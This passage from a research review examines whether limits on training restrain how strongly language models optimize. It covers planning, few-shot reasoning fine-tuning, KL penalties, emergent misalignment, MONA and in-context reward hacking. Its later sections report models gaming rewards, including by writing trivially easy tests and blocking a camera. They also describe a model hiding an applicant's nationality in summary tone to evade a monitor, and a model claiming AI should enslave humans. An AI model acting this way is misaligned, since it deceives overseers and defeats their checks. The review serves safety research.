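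In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched such planning features off, models did worse on "an" cases that they had previously got right. When they made the features five times as strong in cases that a model had got wrong, the model chose "an" far more often. Strengthening the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these had much of the mechanism but often failed to activate it. Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' activity directly and did not train them, but the result shows how a model can have an ability and still need some change before it uses it reliably.

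Planning further ahead was rare. The researchers gave the models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. When they altered the features that represent the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to supply it while the features were still altered. Lines written under the altered features suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

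The Qwen-3 models had already been through instruction tuning, so these results don't separate what pretraining built from what later training added. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on short programming problems. They took 60 problems that the tuned version solved and could classify its approach on 24 of them. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The pretrained version solved all 11 problems that the tuned version had improvised on, but only 7 of the 13 it had planned on.

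One of the problems is to give the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The pretrained version planned for the "2" in this formula but also for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the pretrained model already does, mainly by helping it choose between plans. The sample is small and favours the tuned version, because the researchers selected problems that version could solve, but the tetrahedral example is still a clear case of a small change turning a failed plan into a successful one.

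Size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activity there with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found stronger evidence of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line and shaped the line to fit.

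*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that how far ahead a model looks also depends on the task, and that models retain some information about correct continuations that they don't use. A model needs something like this to choose between options, although storing an alternative isn't the same as comparing it with others.

Pretraining evidently produces some planning, but it is split into separate pieces for particular tasks and usually covers only a few words. Nothing in these studies resembles a planner with a long-term goal of its own. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they run out of simpler ways to improve their predictions, which fits the expectation that tuned habits develop before search. They also point out that pretraining puts little pressure on a model to prepare for later words. If it predicts "a"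 where the text has "an", it still sees the correct article before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so even a fairly short run may reward planning where a very long pretraining run did not.

### Long reasoning from small datasets

Language models can do far more run-time optimization in the text they write than in these hidden computations, because in text they can try an approach, check it and go back. Several teams have found that very little fine-tuning is enough to make a pretrained model work this way.

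Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each paired with a written chain of reasoning. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. They also controlled how long the model reasoned, either by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. Extending the reasoning raised its score from 50% to 57% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. That gain required no further training, so a limit on training would not have prevented it.

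Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned a model on only 817 examples, and it reached 57.1% on AIME problems and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems. They report that earlier fine-tuned models did worse with a hundred times as much data. They hypothesize that complex reasoning needs only a few examples if pretraining has supplied enough knowledge and the examples show the model how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the s1 experiments and describes the ability to reason as "latent in pretrained weights".

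The hypothesis is plausible, but high scores after a small amount of fine-tuning don't prove it. The gain depends on how well the model did beforehand, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was already capable. A thousand examples also contain more information than one might expect, because each includes a whole chain of reasoning to imitate.

Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained language models on a single problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better still. Training on one problem can still involve many gradient steps, because the model can keep writing new answers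 to it and each batch of scored answers produces another update. Capping the number of steps could therefore prevent some of this improvement, even though capping only the amount of data would not.

### Thirteen trained numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited the number of values that training could adjust. LoRA, the usual method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources, freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers even at its smallest setting. Morris and colleagues developed a version, TinyLoRA, that can train as few as one.

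TinyLoRA finds the directions in which each of the model's weight matrices has its strongest effect and combines them in fixed random ways. Training adjusts only the strength of each combination. All the layers can share the same strengths, so training very few numbers can change a great many weights throughout the network.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on six sets of problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved correctly on two of these sets, and the average for all six.

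| Numbers trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87%. The run was also short. Three passes through the data took about 100 gradient steps if each batch contained 256 problems.

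At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so training could produce at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model. In the toy model of tuning and search, this would be a tiny training budget, about a fortieth of a bit for each of the 8,523 problems. The update can't have stored the solutions, so it must have changed how the model approaches problems in general. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, perhaps towards longer answers. In their experiments, models with more trained numbers tended to write longer answers.

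Supervised training, in which the model imitates example solutions, worked much worse with updates this small. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers reached 91%, compared with 83% for imitation. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that imitation also makes the model learn the incidental wording of the solutions. This wording makes up much of the information in a written solution, which contains far more than the single bit, at most, in a mark of right or wrong. All the information in the mark is relevant to the task.

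The paper gives the model's GSM8K score before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so training the 13 numbers could have added 15 percentage points or fewer than 4. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case some of the improvement could be better recall.

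Larger models generally needed fewer trained numbers to nearly match full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues expect that for many tasks, models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained numbers. If they are right, a fixed limit on the size of an update will restrain developers less and less as pretrained models grow.

### How far the policy moves

Neither the number of trained values nor the number of steps determines the KL divergence, so developers have to measure it separately. To test why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the base policy, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions. The model also stayed close when it imitated only its own correct answers, but it moved further for the same accuracy when it imitated answers from other sources. The s1 and LIMO models imitated a fixed set of solutions, and nothing in that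 method tends to keep a policy close to where it started.

In theory, the divergence can be very small. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if a reward only marks answers right or wrong, the closest policy that is always right is the base policy with its wrong answers removed. If the base policy solves a problem 10% of the time, this new policy diverges from it by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% can take as little as 0.04 nats.

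Training in practice may use much more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The trained model solved 19.3% on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model, and its responses were twice as long. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text, except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. There, the hybrid used the trained model's most likely token. The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model this way, but it recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

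These figures give a minimum for the hybrid's divergence from the base policy. A token that isn't the base model's most likely choice has a probability of at most one half, so always choosing it adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, of which it borrowed about 250. The divergence is therefore at least 170 nats per response, or about 0.03 nats per token. A limit of 20 nats per response would have ruled the hybrid out, but a limit of 0.05 nats per token might have allowed it.

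The improvement probably didn't require all of this divergence. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and three quarters of the borrowed tokens in them only changed ordinary wording. The opening word mattered much more. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same, with no other help, recovered 35% of the improvement while adding divergence only at the start of the response.

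Other small changes made the base model worse. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. Adding "Wait" had helped in the s1 experiments, but that model was much larger, had already learned to reason at length, and received the word only when it would otherwise have stopped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, which a fixed rule can't do.

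### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. With enough attempts, the base models caught up with the trained ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach.

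Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that each version of the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

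The base model solved about as many problems in four attempts as the trained model solved in one. Picking the best of four is 2 bits of selection, so at this point on the curve, 460 steps of reinforcement learning had about the same effect as 2 bits of selection. Running the base model four times would give the same improvement to anyone who can check the answers, but others would still need the trained model.

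Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that longer training does add abilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks, and report that it solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed however many attempts it had. They used a KL penalty throughout, but periodically replaced the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model they were training. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

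Counting solved problems can't settle the dispute. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of the base model's successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. A model that fails 256 times might also still succeed with more attempts. The hybrid solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did. Its lead over the base model was nearly as large but not statistically certain. Zhang and colleagues infer that the trained model had learned useful choices, but that its own results understate this because its answers had become less varied. They don't claim that it found kinds of reasoning that the base model lacked.

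They also tested whether making the base model's likely responses even more likely would be enough. A method that does this did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling on AIME problems. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning in the 4-billion-parameter model. The method also made long responses more likely to get stuck in repetition, so the weak results may reflect a flaw in the method as much as in the idea. But if reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, it evidently does so more selectively than by favouring responses that were already likely.

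If Yue and colleagues are right, a cap on reinforcement learning mainly limits how reliably a model reasons, and an operator can make up for much of the lost reliability by having the model make more attempts. Pretraining and test-time compute would then set the real limits. If Liu and colleagues are right, a cap on steps can also prevent a model from acquiring abilities that only long training produces. Both views imply that a capped model keeps the abilities it had at the start. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and similar tasks whose answers a program can check, and from models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

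### Small updates that change aims

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also change what a model appears to be trying to do. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The fine-tuned model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

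In another version of the dataset, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as flawed, but training on these examples did not have the same effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. A cap on the number of examples or gradient steps would limit training on both datasets equally.

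In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for smaller updates that produce the same misalignment. They produced it in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and in a larger model by training a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix along one direction. As with the reasoning results, the size of an update is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behavior.

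One explanation is that pretraining taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Secretly inserting flaws into code is typical of a malicious character, so training on such code may make the model more likely to act like one in general. On this account, the update selects a pattern that the base policy already produces occasionally, and the KL divergence this requires depends on how rare the pattern was. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and a model that says AI should rule doesn't necessarily plan to bring that about. The misaligned answers were also a minority, so they are weak evidence of a stable goal.

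The reasoning experiments have the same limitation as Sokoban and chess, because a model that has found the correct answer can't raise its score. A model that checks its work and tries alternatives is better equipped to find a flaw in a reward model or a program that grades its answers. Whether it would look for such flaws, and how far it would exploit them, depends on what it is pursuing, and accuracy on AIME problems doesn't measure that.

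## Experiments that vary the training limit and measure the result

Researchers can test a limit on training directly by training the same kind of model under several versions of the limit and comparing the results. Existing experiments vary how long training lasts, how many different tasks it includes, how close the model must stay to the base policy, and how far into the future rewards count toward an action's credit. Most of the researchers were asking other questions, so each experiment measures only part of how hard the finished model optimizes.

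### Run-time learning that fades

In-context learning is a modest form of run-time optimization, but it is easy to measure. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed a task that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, could solve in two ways. In each training sequence, the network saw eight labeled images of handwritten characters and then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find one of them and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels and ignore the examples.

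Two tests showed whether the network was copying labels from the examples it was given (in-context learning) or recalling labels it had memorized. In one, the researchers randomly relabelled the characters as 0 or 1, which made memorized labels useless. In the other, none of the examples matched the final image, which made copying useless. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked and then declined, while memorization slowly improved. The network's error on the training task kept falling, so a developer who watched only that number would not have noticed the change.

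The same thing happened in networks of different depths, and when the researchers replaced the images with word representations from a language model. Training on more classes of character slowed the decline of in-context learning. With 256,000 labelled images, 12,800 classes of 20 images produced stronger and longer-lasting in-context learning than 1,600 classes of 160. Making some classes moderately more common than others delayed the peak, but an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing.

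A penalty on large weights had the clearest effect. At the right strength, it stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as the researchers trained the network, and the network memorized very little. The penalty limited training but preserved the run-time method and suppressed the stored answers, which agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that penalties on the weights favour compact procedures. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning did fade, but memorization did not replace it.

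### Why it appears and why it fades

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer network small enough to analyze in detail. By the end of training, the network used both memory and the examples. It remembered which label belonged to the final image, found that label among the examples and copied it, even if the label was now attached to a different image. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two examples, the network followed the swapped labels early in training and gave the memorized label later. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could use either method.

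The second layer copied a label to the output in both methods and hardly changed during the switch, while the first layer took on a new role. The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On training data that only in-context learning could solve, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a finished run on the original data. In-context learning therefore developed faster when a competing method was developing alongside it.

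This result qualifies the argument that search should develop late because its parts are of little use on their own. The slow run supports the argument, since a method with two interdependent parts was hard to find from scratch. But one part can develop early if it is useful for something else, which may already have happened in a pretrained language model.

Whether in-context learning faded depended on the training data as well as the length of training. In the original data, the matching example was a different drawing of the same character as the query, so the network had to recognize a similar image. When Singh and colleagues (2025) used the same image for both the example and the query, in-context learning lasted. It also lasted in a 12-layer network trained with this change.

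### How many different tasks the training includes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of tasks while controlling the total amount of training. Each task was a set of eight weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and one output, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The network had to work out from the examples how to predict the next output.

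The experiment compared the trained networks with two ideal methods. The first stores every training task and works out which of them best fit the examples. The second, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples, favouring small weights, and works as well on new tasks as on training tasks. Networks trained on up to 64 tasks behaved like the first method and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks increased further, the networks' predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression.

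The effect of longer training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, longer training eventually made the network rely more on remembered tasks. Above it, longer training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though remembering the tasks would have given a lower training error. The researchers got the same threshold whether they doubled the number of steps or the number of examples per step.

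Stopping training early could therefore help run-time learning when there are few training tasks, by preserving some ability to learn new ones, but hurt it when there are many, by leaving the general method less accurate. In a smaller network trained on up to about 1,000 tasks, the stopping time that gave the best performance on new tasks grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it.

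The toy model of tuning and search also predicts that diversity favours run-time work. It doesn't predict that run-time work fades with longer training, because longer training never displaces search in that model. In these experiments, either method can do the task, and stored answers can replace run-time work because they reduce the training error slightly more.

### One account of both effects

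Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain fading and task diversity with a single formula. They treat training as a contest between a memorizing method, which assumes that every task is one from training, and a generalizing method, which allows for any task of the same kind. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

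$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the average training error. The last term measures how much more complex the memorizing method is, because a longer list of tasks takes more information to describe. The constants α, β and γ depend on the network and the type of task. At the start of training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network mostly uses the simpler, generalizing method. As N grows, memorizing's advantage in training error accumulates until the network mostly memorizes instead.

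The crossover comes when η is zero, which gives

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before memorizing took over. Adding tasks makes memorizing more complex and can also reduce its advantage over the general method, because a long enough list of remembered tasks gives nearly the same predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predict that the time to this crossover grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and their experiments mostly agree. The best stopping time that Raventós and colleagues measured comes before the crossover, when the network is closest to ridge regression.

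The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. After they fitted its three constants, the formula's predicted odds correlated at 0.98 or higher with the observed balance between the two methods. This strongly supports the formula for tasks with only two competing methods. The researchers acknowledge that other tasks may allow more methods, and that their measure of complexity only roughly indicates how hard a method is for a transformer to implement.

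Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that, once there are enough tasks, longer training only helps the general method. They observed a slow drift towards memorizing even at high task diversity. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found might therefore be the number of tasks above which the general method takes longer to fade than their training runs lasted. But under the formula, the crossover time can approach infinity if the two methods make almost identical predictions, so the general method could still last indefinitely.

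The results don't extend simply to large models. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the layers that process each token separately increased memorization. But Singh and colleagues (2023) found that widening the representation shared by all the layers made in-context learning last longer, apparently because it no longer competed with memorization for space.

### Why early stopping could leave more run-time learning

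Capping training steps near the peak would produce a network that learns more from its prompt at run time, and relies less on stored answers, than the fully trained one. A cap set before the peak might stop training before the network acquires this ability. Singh and colleagues (2023) suggest early stopping as a way to preserve in-context learning, which they regard as valuable.

But in-context learning of this kind is only a weak example of goal-directed search. A network that finds a matching image and copies its label does not propose several actions, predict their consequences and choose the one that best serves a goal. Ridge regression is closer, since it finds the weights that minimize a measure of error, but a standard formula gives those weights without any need to try alternatives. Some researchers have suggested that transformers internally do something like gradient descent when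 they learn from a prompt, but Raventós and colleagues say more experiments are needed to show that trained networks do this.

In these experiments, fitting the examples better normally just produces a better prediction, so there is nothing to push to a harmful extreme. The experiments show that less training can leave a network doing more useful computation at run time, but they don't show that it makes a system pursue a goal more intensely. The networks are also tiny compared with commercial language models. In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no case of in-context learning fading in a large language model, possibly because natural language contains so many rare words.

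### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether staying close to the original model prevents narrow fine-tuning from making a model broadly malicious. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples, and some runs added a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original.

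They then asked the models eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. They also tested each model on new questions from its training topic. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge rated as misaligned but coherent.

| Training data | Other subjects: no penalty | Other subjects: KL penalty | Training topic: no penalty | Training topic: KL penalty |
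| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

On other subjects, the penalty reduced misaligned answers by at least 90% for every dataset, even though the researchers calculated the divergence only on the training data. The models also gave far fewer incoherent answers with the penalty.

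On the training topic, misaligned answers fell by 31% to 62%. This drop is useful when the training data are harmful, but it suggests that the penalty also limits learning in general. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on harmless tasks, including an invented arithmetic in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. In the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

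On more realistic tasks, the penalty reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on a set of questions in Faroese from 0% to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty and to 88% with it. A KL penalty discourages behaviour that is unlikely under the original model, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. The swapped arithmetic may be harder to learn with the penalty because the original model assigns a high probability to treating a plus sign as addition, so each correct answer under the new rules requires a large divergence.

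The kind of change being penalized also mattered. Another method they tested penalizes changes in the network's internal activity instead of its outputs. At the strength they chose, it had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. When the model was trained on legal advice, for example, 26.8% of its answers on other subjects were misaligned, slightly more than with no penalty.

Changing the training data worked at least as well as limiting the distance from the original model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples equal to 5% of the dataset, choosing answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. This reduced misaligned answers on other subjects by 94% on average, and the models still learned the narrow task.

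Most of these figures come from single runs, and the comparison depends on how strongly each method was applied. The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and others in which even minimal training without the penalty allowed the misalignment to spread. The experiment by Kaczér and colleagues shows that a KL penalty can prevent a change in character while it is applied. It measured the models' answers to questions but didn't test how they planned or how far they would go to reach a goal.

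### KL penalties against reward hacking

Tests of whether stronger KL penalties reduce reward hacking have been less encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write answers that another language model would rate highly, once without a penalty and once at each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge that was not used in training, all the resulting models hacked the reward to a similar extent.

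In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger KL penalty kept a one-billion-parameter model closer to its starting point but also restricted exploration. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The paper instead proposes suppressing only updates where the reward model seems unreliable. This method reached a higher peak on the measure of true quality than any KL penalty tested, at a moderate distance from the starting model.

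A stronger KL penalty can remove a benefit of training. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made hacks less common among the rewarded answers. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A KL penalty favours the base policy's mixture of rewarded answers, so it helps only if that mixture contains fewer hacks than training would otherwise produce.

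These three papers measured the penalty's effect only on the kind of task used for training, so they don't show whether a tighter penalty would make a model less likely to optimize for a proxy on other kinds of task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures hacking outside the training task, on two other collections of programming problems. Hacking on those problems fell as the researchers increased a penalty during training, but that penalty was part of the reward, so it changed which behaviour training favoured and did not directly limit how much training could change the model.

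### Training that looks only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also changed what training favours, in this case by limiting how far ahead it looks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow later. It can therefore teach an agent to take a step that is useless in itself but sets up a profitable hack. MONA credits each action only with

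$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing the action's actual consequences. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

The simplest test is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The developers want it to push in one box, and the camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera, which leaves it free to push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, but ordinary reinforcement learning still encourages it because it leads to an extra point later. MONA gives blocking the camera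 no credit for the later point, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it.

In this test, the researchers varied the horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count towards an action. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon produced good performance without cheating. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to directly testing how a training limit affects how extreme the result is, but the agent was tiny and followed a table of best actions.

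### Hidden cheating in language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The pattern held in ten runs of each method.

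In the second task, the model summarized a loan application, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same income and expenses as a cause for concern.

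The monitor detected almost nothing, but the model's decisions were much more accurate than they could have been without the hidden information. Changing the nationality on the applications sharply reduced its accuracy. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The loan task also gives some evidence about the length of training. Early in an ordinary run, the model learned to cheat in a way that required little coordination between the summary and the decision. Later, it learned a more effective way that coordinated the two. A cap on training steps might have prevented the later kind of cheating, but the model would already have begun to cheat.

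The base policy also influenced the result. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone. They think it did this because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

### What a short training horizon leaves open

MONA limits what training selects for, not how much training is done. The researchers used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training and changed only how those rewards counted towards earlier actions. A developer could train with MONA for millions of steps and move the policy a long way from the base policy. A cap on ordinary training keeps the incentive to set up a later hack and only gives the policy less opportunity to learn to do so.

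MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) also points out that an agent with a short horizon can still adopt a hack that earns immediate reward. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

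The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

Training with MONA also sacrifices some performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so training with MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered detectable enough to correct. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

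Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But the proof concerns the training objective, and a trained network may have a different inner objective. They acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might carry out multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. They also cite Richard Ngo's criticism that short-sighted training can still produce a system that learns to optimize at run time. Language models are trained to predict one token at a time but write coherent paragraphs, so a short training horizon doesn't imply short-sighted behaviour. If a base policy already plans towards a goal many steps away, MONA removes one reason for training to strengthen that planning but doesn't remove the planning.

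## Finished models that push a proxy too far while running

When a finished model revises its work in response to a score, the revisions can keep raising the score after the work has stopped improving. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this inference-stage reward hacking. The more common name is in-context reward hacking, where "in-context" means that the model adapts only through the text in its context window.

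### Feedback loops with fixed weights

Two teams described the effect in 2024. Alexander Pan and others had a language model rewrite tweets repeatedly to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. A different team (Pan, He and colleagues) noted in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) that the tweet experiment used simulated people and measured a side effect. They wanted to know whether a score could also diverge from the quality it was supposed to measure.

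The experiment started with 23 college application essays. A language model acting as judge read an essay, wrote feedback on it and gave it scores from 1 to 10. The same model, acting as author under different instructions, used the feedback to rewrite the essay. The judge then assessed the new version, and the loop ran five times. Human graders used the same scoring guide as the judge but saw only one version of each essay.

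With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human graders saw continuing improvement only in grammar and punctuation. They thought the ideas, detail and style stopped improving after one rewrite or got worse in the last few.

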